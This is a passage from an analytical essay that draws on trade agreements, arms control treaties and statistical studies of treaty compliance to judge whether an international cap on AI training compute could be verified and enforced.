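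Members have brought 55 new disputes since the appeals court stopped functioning, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026), and many losing parties have chosen not to appeal. This suggests that a large group of states can keep an adjudication system partly working without its most powerful member. Such a system would be less useful for AI, because the United States controls most of the compute that an agreement would limit.

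Since 1998, WTO members had committed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as software downloads. Renewing that commitment also required consensus, and it lapsed in March 2026 because members could not agree. By May, 60 of them had accepted a permanent ban on these duties among themselves. A temporary limit on AI training could lapse in the same way if extending it required every party's consent.

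### American tariffs in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Trump administration used emergency powers to impose tariffs on most of the world. The tariffs exceeded the limits the US had accepted at the WTO and treated members unequally, with rates that differed by country. The US Supreme Court, rather than the WTO, stopped them in February 2026 by ruling that the emergency law did not authorise tariffs, as Mondaq's *New Section 301 Tariffs Demonstrate Rededication To U.S. Trade Policy* (2026) recounts. Within days the administration put a 10% tariff on nearly all imports under a law that allows such tariffs for up to 150 days. When that tariff expired in July, the administration used Section 301 to impose tariffs of 10% to 12.5% on 60 economies, which it accused of failing to keep out goods made with forced labour.

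The credit rating agency Fitch then put the average American tariff, weighted by imports, at 7.4%, according to Lanka Business Online's *US Effective Tariff Rate Falls to 7.4% on Latest Tariffs* (2026). That was about three times the 2024 level. The average was 22.3% on goods from China and 3.7% on goods from Mexico. In November the administration proposed further tariffs on 14 economies, with main rates of up to 15% for the EU and up to 35% for Vietnam, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026).

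An earlier case suggests how a panel would rule on Brazil's new complaint. In September 2020, a panel upheld China's complaint about Section 301 tariffs on some $250 billion of its goods, according to Space War's *WTO faults US over Trump's China tariffs* (2020). The United States appealed to the WTO's blocked appeals court, which could not hear the case, so the dispute was left unresolved. Brazil's case could end the same way.

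Some governments have retaliated without waiting for a ruling. After the United States put 50% tariffs on many Canadian goods in August 2026, Canada announced tariffs on nearly 900 products, according to Avalara's *How 2026 tariffs will impact global trade* (2026). Others, including the EU and Japan, have negotiated lower rates.

American officials now challenge the commitments themselves. In a December 2025 paper, USTR told the WTO that the most-favoured-nation rule belonged to an era that had passed. A letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2025) replied that Congress had written the rule into American law and that a paper prepared without consulting Congress could not change the US position. Yet the United States remains a WTO member and attends its meetings. A powerful state can thus escape much of a treaty without leaving it, so a government that joined an AI agreement with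 the United States could not rely on the withdrawal clause to warn it that the United States would stop complying.

### The Montreal Protocol

Governments have been more successful at limiting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, rich countries agreed to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. They soon tightened the schedule, and by 1996 they had phased out nearly all uses. Developing countries got ten more years and, from 1991, money from a fund that rich countries financed. China and India joined only after governments agreed on the fund.

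Members of the Montreal Protocol stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. They also restricted imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty therefore risked losing both its supplies and its export markets. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it met the same limits, so they penalized CFC use rather than refusal to sign. The protocol now has 198 parties, including every UN member state. It is the closest real case to Nordhaus's club, although its fund gave poorer countries a second reason to join.

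The protocol also took away some of its members' right to change policy. If members can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the decision binds even those who voted against it. In practice, members have always decided by consensus.

Governments gave up much less than the size of the cuts suggests, because companies could replace CFCs. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and manufacturers had switched to other propellants. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said it could develop substitutes for other uses in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Producers that expected to sell the substitutes had reason to accept a worldwide limit. The US Environmental Protection Agency also estimated that the United States would gain more than $1.3 trillion over the long run even if it cut CFCs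 alone, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, at a cost of about $21 billion.

In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. By 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. Detecting the cheating took years even though monitoring stations could measure the gas directly, and a secret training run emits no such gas.

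Chips resemble CFCs in that a few companies make them and members could withhold them from outsiders. But CFCs could be replaced with coolants that keep food cold without harming the ozone layer. The closest substitute for a large training run is a better algorithm that produces an equally capable model with less compute, and that model would be as dangerous as the one the cap was meant to prevent.

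## Arms control agreements and the problem of inspection

Arms inspections may reveal a great deal that would help an enemy attack the country, while checking a factory for CFCs reveals little. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons. Arms races are expensive, and by their figures the world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. Two rivals that could keep the same balance with fewer weapons would both save money. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain why they don't, since a state could prove its good faith by letting the other side inspect anything.

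### Why inspections can be dangerous

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might secretly build a new weapon, and its rival tries to find out whether it has. A deal holds only if the chance of detection is high enough to deter cheating. But inspectors also see how well a base is guarded and what else it contains. If the rival learns too much, it may gain more by attacking, or by starting an arms race from a stronger position, than by keeping the deal.

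Suppose, with invented figures, that a cheating state has a 20% chance each year of finishing the weapon. Each year's attempt uses resources worth 1, finishing is worth 30, and the deal is worth 10. Leaving out discounting, the expected gain from a year of cheating is 0.2 × 30 − 1 = 5. The state loses the deal if the rival detects the project or if the state finishes the weapon, because the rival would then notice. If t is the chance of detection in a year when the weapon isn't finished, the expected loss is 10 × (0.2 + 0.8t), so the state complies if t is at least 37.5%. If faster work raised the yearly chance of finishing to 30%, t would have to be at least about 71%.

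Suppose the rival's spies and satellites have a 25% chance of detecting the project, and inspections good enough to raise this chance above 60% would also reveal how to attack successfully. In the slower case, the two states can agree on inspections that raise the chance of detection to between 37.5% and 60%. In the faster case, any inspections that would catch a cheat would also be too dangerous to allow, so the states cannot reach a deal.

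Coe and Vaynman test whether the danger of inspections can prevent arms control deals by examining Iraq after 1990, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. They estimate that the arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but three settings can't show how often the danger of inspections prevented a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must be seriously open to a deal before verification matters.

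### When civilian and military uses look alike

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have extended the theory to technologies with both civilian and military uses. They ask how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need closer access when the uses look alike, and that access reveals more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used. Vaynman and Volpe applied this to 29 cases covering 24 technologies, some of which they counted more than once because the technology had changed.

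| Civilian and military uses | Range of uses | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | 2 | Agreements, including limits on long-range missiles |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | 6 | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons, none on the other three |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | 16 | Agreements in many cases, with restricted inspections or none |
| Hard to tell apart | Wide | 5 | One agreement, on biological weapons, without inspections |

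The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons, and failed each time. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also destroy it, and the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections could disclose too much about American military and civilian activities in space.

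The pattern fits the theory, but Vaynman and Volpe classified the technologies after the negotiations had ended, and some of the groups are very small.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were heading for a battleship race that would have strained all their budgets. In 1922 they agreed with France and Italy to limit the total tonnage of their largest warships. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japan had asked for 70% of the American tonnage. It accepted 60%, partly because the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific. American codebreakers had also read the Japanese delegates' instructions and knew the delegates were allowed to accept 60%.

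The naval treaty had no inspections. Shipyards built battleships in the open over several years, so the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one before long. The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, so inspectors would have had to go inside them. Britain objected because inspectors would have discovered how low its military stocks were, which the minister in charge of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". France relied on a British guarantee against German attack and might have stopped believing in it if it had learned of the shortage.

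Competition moved to cruisers, because the treaty limited their size but not their number. A second treaty limited their number in 1930. Italy and Japan built some cruisers heavier than allowed, and the other members did little about it. In December 1934 Japan gave two years' notice that it was leaving. Britain, the United States and France agreed on looser limits among themselves and then built more ships. In 1937 Japan began building the battleship Yamato, which was almost twice the old maximum size. Foreign navies knew that Japan was building battleships but badly underestimated their size.

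Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty because its politics had changed and its navy wanted equality, so better inspections would not have kept it in. But the notice period and the slow pace of shipbuilding gave its rivals time to respond. Breakout time is how long a state needs, once it starts breaking an agreement, to gain the advantage the agreement denied it. It was several years for a battleship, whereas a training run takes a few months.

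### The test ban of 1963

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for 13 days the two countries were close to nuclear war. McGuire, a former American official who worked on arms control with Russia, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that this crisis made arms control possible. McGuire says nuclear talks had produced nothing substantive before the crisis. Nine months later, the two governments had agreed on a hotline and the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

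The treaty, which Britain also signed, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did not cover underground tests because the governments could not agree on inspections. On a seismograph, an underground explosion can look like an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. By early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year, while the Soviet Union offered two or three. The governments therefore banned only the tests that each could detect with its own instruments.

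The United States and the Soviet Union carried out more nuclear tests after signing the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963 than before. Some underground explosions leaked radioactive debris across borders, which the treaty prohibited, but the two sides only complained to each other. France and China refused to sign and continued testing in the atmosphere for years. The Cuban missile crisis may have made leaders more willing to agree, but it did not make them accept the inspections they had rejected.

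### Satellites, SALT I and the ABM Treaty

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles, with inspections, and the Soviet Union refused. Eight years later they signed two agreements that required no inspectors. SALT I froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, later reduced to one, with up to 100 interceptors per site. Each government checked the other's compliance by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them.

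Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites with making missile limits easier to check. Vaynman and Volpe note that American intelligence had already found the main Soviet launch sites by 1962, but could not easily tell military missiles from space rockets, which used the same boosters and launch pads. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets stood on open pads at well-known sites. Better satellites and this separation probably both helped. If the main obstacle was poor cameras, better sensors might be enough to check a limit on AI training. But if it was the similarity between missiles and space rockets, governments would have to make large training runs look different from other computing, for example by confining them to registered sites.

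Governments may also sign arms control agreements to gain an advantage over their rivals. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) identifies the three purposes of arms control as disarmament, stability and advantage, and shows that President Nixon's negotiators combined them in the ABM Treaty. SALT I counted launchers, so the United States and the Soviet Union could still compete by putting several warheads on each missile, and their arsenals kept growing.

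In 1983 an American satellite photographed a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The United States protested but stayed in the treaty. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation, and it later dismantled the radar. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute, complains that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The six-year wait for the Soviet admission fits that complaint, though the Soviet Union eventually complied.

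The United States ended the ABM Treaty, giving six months' notice in December 2001, because it wanted to build missile defences that the treaty prohibited. Russia responded by abandoning START II, which would have eliminated land-based missiles with multiple warheads.

### On-site inspections under the INF Treaty

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Satellites alone could not verify compliance, because the missiles were small and travelled on mobile launchers. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, American negotiators proposed inspections of almost any missile site at any time. The Soviet Union refused. American officials then realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, since Soviet inspectors might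 learn about stealth technology and manufacturing methods.

The later plan was much narrower, letting each side keep inspectors at the gates of one missile factory in the other's territory. At the Soviet factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted missiles made there. Soviet leaders also decided that their generals had been resisting inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

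This is strong evidence for Coe and Vaynman's theory, because the missiles stayed the same while the inspection plan changed. But Mikhail Gorbachev had also come to power in 1985, and he wanted to cut military spending and improve relations with the West, so the new inspection plan can't be the only cause.

The right to inspect under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the treaty banned, which Russia denied. The United States left the treaty in 2019, citing the alleged violation and complaining that China was free to build such missiles. Within weeks of leaving, the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have prohibited.

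### The Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iraq and North Korea

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep nuclear weapons, and they made a vague promise to disarm. Other members promised never to acquire them, in return for help with civilian nuclear power. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that these members do not turn civilian material into bombs. In 1967, a senior American official explained that inspections were needed because other countries could often find a nuclear plant by themselves but usually couldn't tell what was happening inside it. Data centres present much the same difficulty.

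Vaynman and Volpe think states accepted inspections of nuclear plants because the plants are separate from the rest of the armed forces and the economy. West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors might steal nuclear technology, but they also wanted to reassure Moscow that they were not building a bomb.

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited the sites it had declared. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council forced it to accept inspectors with far wider powers, who uncovered a large secret nuclear weapons programme. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a stronger model agreement that covers undeclared sites, but states can decline to sign it.

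Coe and Vaynman report that Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors' visits to presidential palaces and to one of its security services. That service was responsible both for concealing the weapons programmes and for guarding Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq would have cooperated with inspectors, and avoided the war, if inspections had not endangered the regime. That is hard to know, since American leaders had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone. But the case shows that a state with no active weapons programme to hide may still refuse inspectors, and that a rival can misread the refusal.

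North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared, and the next year it announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended that decision, and in 1994 it agreed to freeze its reactor in exchange for fuel oil and two civilian reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but North Korea still has nuclear weapons. Inspectors had detected the problem in 1992, but no response that the other members were willing to use would have stopped the program.

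### Biological and chemical weapons compared

Governments have banned both biological and chemical weapons outright, but they set up inspections only for chemical ones.

| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 1972 | 1993 |
| Limit | No developing, making or stockpiling | No developing, making, stockpiling or using |
| Inspection | None | Regular visits to declared weapons sites and chemical plants, and surprise visits at a member's request |
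| Main breach | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme into the early 1990s | Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013 |
| Response | Protests, then visits agreed with the United States and Britain, which soon lapsed | Western air strikes in 2017 and 2018, and the loss of Syria's voting rights in 2021 |

A laboratory can use the same equipment to grow a vaccine or a biological weapon, and can turn a small sample into a dangerous stock within weeks. Chemical arsenals weighed thousands of tonnes and were easier to find. They had little other military use, so inspecting them exposed few other military secrets. Inspections posed a greater risk to chemical companies, which pressed for rules to protect their trade secrets. By 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes.

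In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for biological weapons, arguing that inspectors would miss cheating while exposing company secrets and its own defences against biological attack. That is close to what the theory predicts. It is harder to explain with the theory why governments signed the biological convention with no means of checking compliance. They probably signed because they thought they were giving up little. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, when it already had nuclear weapons and doubted that biological ones would be useful in war. Few governments have such a low opinion of the usefulness of advanced AI.

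### The end of New START

New START was the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), it let each side deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers. Each could inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency measures in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. The United States responded by withholding its own data. The treaty expired in February 2026.

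Governments have not agreed on a replacement. Russia offered to keep to the warhead limit for another year if the United States did the same, and says it received no answer (VietNamNet, *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*). In September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). The United States wants China to take part. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek 2026) cites a Pentagon projection that China will have 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade. China replies that its arsenal is far smaller than the other two countries' arsenals, and Russia wants British and French weapons taken into account.

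On 19 November 2026 Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, declared that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the declaration would not force anyone to comply.

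The United States and Russia accepted a system of inspections for years, then lost it through a pandemic, a war and a dispute over which other countries should be bound. The danger of inspections explains little of that loss. An AI agreement between the United States and China could fail in the same way even if engineers solved every problem of inspection.

### How far AI chips resemble weapons

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison say that AI has uses throughout the economy, is digital and hard to detect, and comes largely from private companies. They add that experts disagree about its risks and that it changes quickly. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it shows which nuclear policies would not work for AI.

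The comparison with arms control works best for the supply of chips. Coe and Vaynman point out that a ban is easier to check at a stage that needs a few large, slow facilities. For nuclear weapons, that stage is the production of uranium or plutonium, since a state can assemble and test the other parts of a bomb at many small sites. The 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme relied on close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but not of military bases. Under an equivalent agreement on AI, inspectors would monitor chip factories and the largest data centres but not software. They could count chips as they left the factory, much as arms inspectors counted missiles.

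The INF Treaty banned every missile of a certain type, so finding a single one proved a violation. An agreement on training would leave millions of chips in lawful use, and outsiders can't easily tell training from inference. Inspectors inside a data centre might also see the secrets of banks, hospitals and armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI, like anti-satellite weapons, to be widely used and its military and civilian uses to be hard to tell apart, and they predict that controls on military AI will fail. They suggest limiting what states do with AI instead of what they build, although a government could then respond only after the harm was done.

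There are two reasons to be less pessimistic about a limit on training. Vaynman and Volpe left components such as microprocessors out of their data, so their forecast goes beyond the cases they studied. More importantly, a ceiling on all large training runs would cover civilian and military models alike, so inspectors would need to know only whether someone was training a model above the limit, not what it was for. Coe and Vaynman note in a footnote that the great powers could have similarly banned all motor vehicles between the wars. That would have made it easier to check for tanks but deprived everyone of cars and lorries. A training limit would be less drastic, because people could keep using existing models and companies could still train smaller ones.

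Limiting AI training would mean giving up commercial revenue, which weakens the basic case for a deal. In the model that Coe and Vaynman use, arming only costs money, so two rivals that stop always have savings to share. But companies that train better AI systems hope to sell them. If governments expect those systems to bring in more than they cost, and see little danger, both sides may prefer the race even with perfect inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided much of this problem by letting members keep nuclear power.

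In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper written with AI assistance, Dasdan (2025) claims that AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons in eight respects. One is that newcomers can enter the field easily. This is doubtful for the largest models, given how much they cost to train and how few companies make the chips. It would become more plausible if better algorithms let small groups train dangerous models cheaply.

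Negotiators could also try to limit what inspectors learn. The sensor at the Soviet missile factory is an encouraging precedent, though engineers would first have to show that a similar device could work in a data centre. Another option is an independent inspectorate that reports only whether a state has complied. Coe and Vaynman warn that both sides must trust it to report cheating and keep everything else secret, and the CIA's use of inspectors in Iraq gives governments reason to doubt that it would.

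### Whether rivals need a shock first

McGuire thinks China is unlikely to accept serious limits on AI, partly because its leaders never went through anything like the Cuban missile crisis. He also thinks an agreement would currently be impossible to verify. He does not want to wait for a disaster, however, and recommends tighter export controls to put China so far behind that it would see even modest limits on American AI as a benefit.

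Nuclear history gives some reason to doubt that plan. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union refused. Hatz reports the view of Boudreaux and colleagues that Moscow saw the proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. Japan did accept an inferior position in the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, but it came to resent the terms and later left. These cases suggest that a weaker state may reject an agreement that locks in its disadvantage, or sign it and leave later.

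Rivals do not always need a crisis to agree on arms control. In 1959, three years before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union joined ten other countries in banning military bases and nuclear explosions in Antarctica, with a right to inspect any site there. This was an easy concession because Antarctica had little military value. SALT I and the INF Treaty came many years after the missile crisis, and better monitoring and changes in leadership explain them at least as well as the crisis does. According to New Books Network's summary, Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest makes arms control possible. Gorbachev's rise fits that account.

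A shock does not always produce an agreement either. The atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 killed well over 100,000 people and led governments to discuss international control that would have seemed fanciful a few years earlier, but the Baruch Plan still failed. No AI incident so far has come close to that scale. If one did frighten leaders into negotiating, the test ban suggests they would begin with limits each side could already check for itself.

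## Statistical studies of whether treaties change behaviour

Historians of trade and arms control mostly write about famous agreements, so their cases can't show how often a treaty changes what governments do. Political scientists have tried to find out by comparing many states or many treaties. They agree that most governments keep most of the treaties they sign, but governments also tend to sign treaties they expect to keep.

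### How a useless treaty can look effective

Suppose negotiators invite 100 states to join a cap on AI training. In 90 of them, no company could afford a run above the cap, and two more have already decided against such runs. Those 92 states sign, while the other eight stay out and train above the cap. A researcher comparing the two groups would find that all the members and none of the outsiders stayed within the cap, even though the treaty didn't change any state's behaviour.

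Suppose that one of the eight had also signed, and had cancelled a large run because of the treaty. The researcher would count 93 members that all complied and seven outsiders that all exceeded the ceiling. The compliance rates would still be 100% and zero, even though the treaty had stopped a training run.

In the first case, the treaty's apparent success is a selection effect. To rule that out, a researcher has to estimate what the members would have done without the treaty, which nobody can observe.

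### Whether compliance is high because treaties ask little

In the early 1990s several scholars, including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, argued that states generally comply with treaties even when nobody enforces them. They attributed most violations to vague wording, weak administration or economic changes that governments can't control, and concluded that other members should offer help instead of punishment.

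Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the scholars' finding but rejected their advice. They compared the scholars to a school board member who concludes that rehearsals are useless because an orchestra makes few mistakes after its rehearsals have been cut, when the orchestra may have switched to easier music.

They proposed measuring a treaty's difficulty by its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their repeated tariff game, both states start with tariffs of 100%. As the agreed cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. Two rounds of retaliation by the injured state are enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. A treaty with weak penalties can therefore have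 an excellent compliance record if it requires little change. For example, a cap on AI training would have such a record if it were set above any run that companies were planning.

Downs and his co-authors then looked at real agreements. The SALT II arms treaty would have let the American and Soviet arsenals grow by 50% to 70%. Most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol. In trade and in European integration, where governments kept making deeper commitments, they also gave courts more power to deal with violations.

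The INF Treaty and the later cuts in long-range missiles fit the argument less well, because they were deep but had no provision for punishment. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so the cuts may have been a smaller departure than they appear. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since any state that gave up a lot can be said to have no longer wanted it. They also concede that their measure of depth is crude. It relies on the situation when the treaty was signed, or on the trend before that. They show convincingly that high compliance can mislead, but have much less evidence of how often it does.

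### The IMF's rule on foreign currency

Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, tested whether treaties change behaviour by studying a commitment that governments were free to make or decline. Under Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty, a government must let people obtain foreign currency to pay for imports, interest and other current transactions. Members could put off accepting this obligation for decades, but they couldn't later withdraw their acceptance. The IMF offered no direct reward for accepting and seldom punished violations, and governments were tempted to break the rule whenever foreign currency ran short.

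Her data covered 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. She estimated the chance that a government would restrict payments in a given year, taking account of economic growth, currency reserves, the balance of payments, swings in trade prices, IMF loans and the time since it last had restrictions. For two countries alike in these respects, the chance was 87% without the Article VIII commitment and 69% with it. The gap was widest, at 27 percentage points, two years after a country lifted its restrictions, but shrank to about two points by the fifth year and was practically gone by the sixth.

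Simmons thinks governments complied to protect their reputation with investors and traders. As evidence, she found that a government was much more likely to break the rule when others in its region were breaking it, which makes a single violator stand out less. Countries with a strong rule of law at home broke it less often, while democracy made no clear difference. Countries that borrowed from the IMF broke it more often, which suggests that the IMF wasn't enforcing it. Some governments took little notice of their promise, such as the Dominican Republic, which had restrictions in all 31 years.

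Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, re-examined the same data. Before any adjustment, countries that had accepted Article VIII had restrictions in 26% of the years observed, and the others in 76%. But the countries that signed had mostly changed their behaviour beforehand. Over roughly the four years before signing, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. The IMF usually urged governments to sign only after they had removed most of their restrictions, so this fall fits the view that the IMF was picking countries that were already complying.

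Some reasons that lead a state both to sign a treaty and to comply with it, such as a finance minister's belief in open markets, don't appear in economic data. In an ordinary statistical model, their influence looks like an effect of the treaty. Von Stein therefore estimated three equations together, one for which states sign, one for whether signatories restrict payments and one for whether non-signatories do. If a state signs even though its measured circumstances made that unlikely, it probably had some unmeasured reason. She found that such states also restricted payments less than their measured circumstances would predict.

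Finally, von Stein calculated how an average non-signatory would have behaved if it had signed. In its first year without restrictions, it would have been 13 percentage points less likely to bring them back. From the second year, signing would have made almost no difference. She attributes between 31% and 95% of the ordinary estimate to selection. In her view, Article VIII mainly screened out governments that were unlikely to comply.

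### The reply to von Stein

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, agree that selection is a real problem but think von Stein concludes too much from it. They argue that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them, because a government that signs sincerely may still be tempted to break the treaty later. Governments may also lift restrictions early because they intend to sign, in which case the treaty caused some of the improvement before signing. Von Stein had considered this and doubted it, because restrictions became more common again after the year of signing, and a government that had changed its policy to build a reputation would be unlikely to give that reputation up so soon.

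Their statistical objections are stronger. Von Stein's model includes a marker for the years after a country has signed. Only signatories can have that marker, so it predicts signing perfectly, and the standard method then has no valid solution. Simmons and Hopkins also ran her model without its correction for unmeasured motives. If selection explained most of the difference between the two studies, the estimated effect should have returned to about 27 points. It rose only from about 13 to 16 points, and it still nearly disappeared a year later. Most of the difference came from other choices, especially how each model handled the time since a country's last restrictions.

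They then followed 66 countries that had signed, each for the four years before signing, the year of signing and the year after. They tried to match each with a six-year period in a country that had not signed but had the same record of restrictions and a similar estimated chance of signing. To capture political will, they also compared countries on democracy, openness to foreign capital and membership of the GATT or WTO. They found matches for 42 to 47 of the 66, depending on how they filled gaps in the data.

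| Study | Method | Reduction in the chance of restrictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons | Adjusts for measured economic conditions | 18, with a peak of 27 |
| Von Stein | Also adjusts for unmeasured motives | 13 in the first year, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Matched countries, year of signing | 17.7 (95% interval −0.7 to 35.6) |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Matched countries, year after signing | 24.2 (95% interval 3.9 to 43.1) |

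Simmons and Hopkins make a good case that von Stein overstated the role of selection, but their own estimate is uncertain. The effect a year after signing could be anywhere from small to very large, their analysis drops about a third of the signatories because there is no similar country to compare them with, and matching can't remove a motive that none of their measures captures. Article VIII probably kept some governments from reimposing restrictions in the first year or two after lifting them, when they were most likely to do so.

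For AI, a treaty's effect on reluctant states matters more. Simmons and Hopkins used von Stein's model to estimate this effect for countries that had restrictions the year before. They found that signing reduced the chance of further restrictions by about 14 percentage points for an average signatory, and would have reduced it by about 10 for an average non-signatory. The margins of error overlap, so the difference may not be real. If it is, researchers who study only signatories will overestimate how much a treaty would change the behaviour of other states.

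### A review of 224 treaty evaluations

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) combines research on treaties in many fields. Hoffman writes for Democracy Without Borders that over ten years the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations. They pooled the results of the 82 better ones.

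Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Article VIII is a finance treaty, so the long argument over whether it worked concerns a field where treaties tend to work. A cap on AI training would have more in common with arms control than with trade or finance.

Enforcement mechanisms were the only features under negotiators' control that seemed able to make treaties in other fields work better. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman suggest them to policymakers as a possible remedy. The finding supports the argument that Downs and his co-authors made in 1996 about the need for enforcement. But "enforcement" is a broad category here, and the research plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, lists legal penalties, fines and "naming and shaming" as examples. Negotiators therefore can't tell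 from the result whether an AI agreement would need trade sanctions or only a body that publishes violations.

Selection could distort the finding on enforcement. Penalties will look more effective than they are if governments accept them mostly when they already mean to comply, and less effective than they are if governments add them mostly where the temptation to cheat is strong. Many of the evaluations also measure outcomes such as trade or health, which may not improve even if members fully comply. The 224 evaluations cover only a small part of the world's more than 250,000 treaties, probably the part that researchers found easiest to measure.

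### Treaty clauses, withdrawals and nuclear weapons

Governments often leave enforcement out of treaties. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos drew a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty collection, which avoids the bias toward famous ones. She reported in 2007 and 2016 that only about half had provisions for settling disputes. Her research also suggests that negotiators add monitoring and punishment when members have a strong incentive to cheat, much as Guzman's theory would predict. If that pattern holds, a serious cap on AI training would need stricter clauses than most treaties have.

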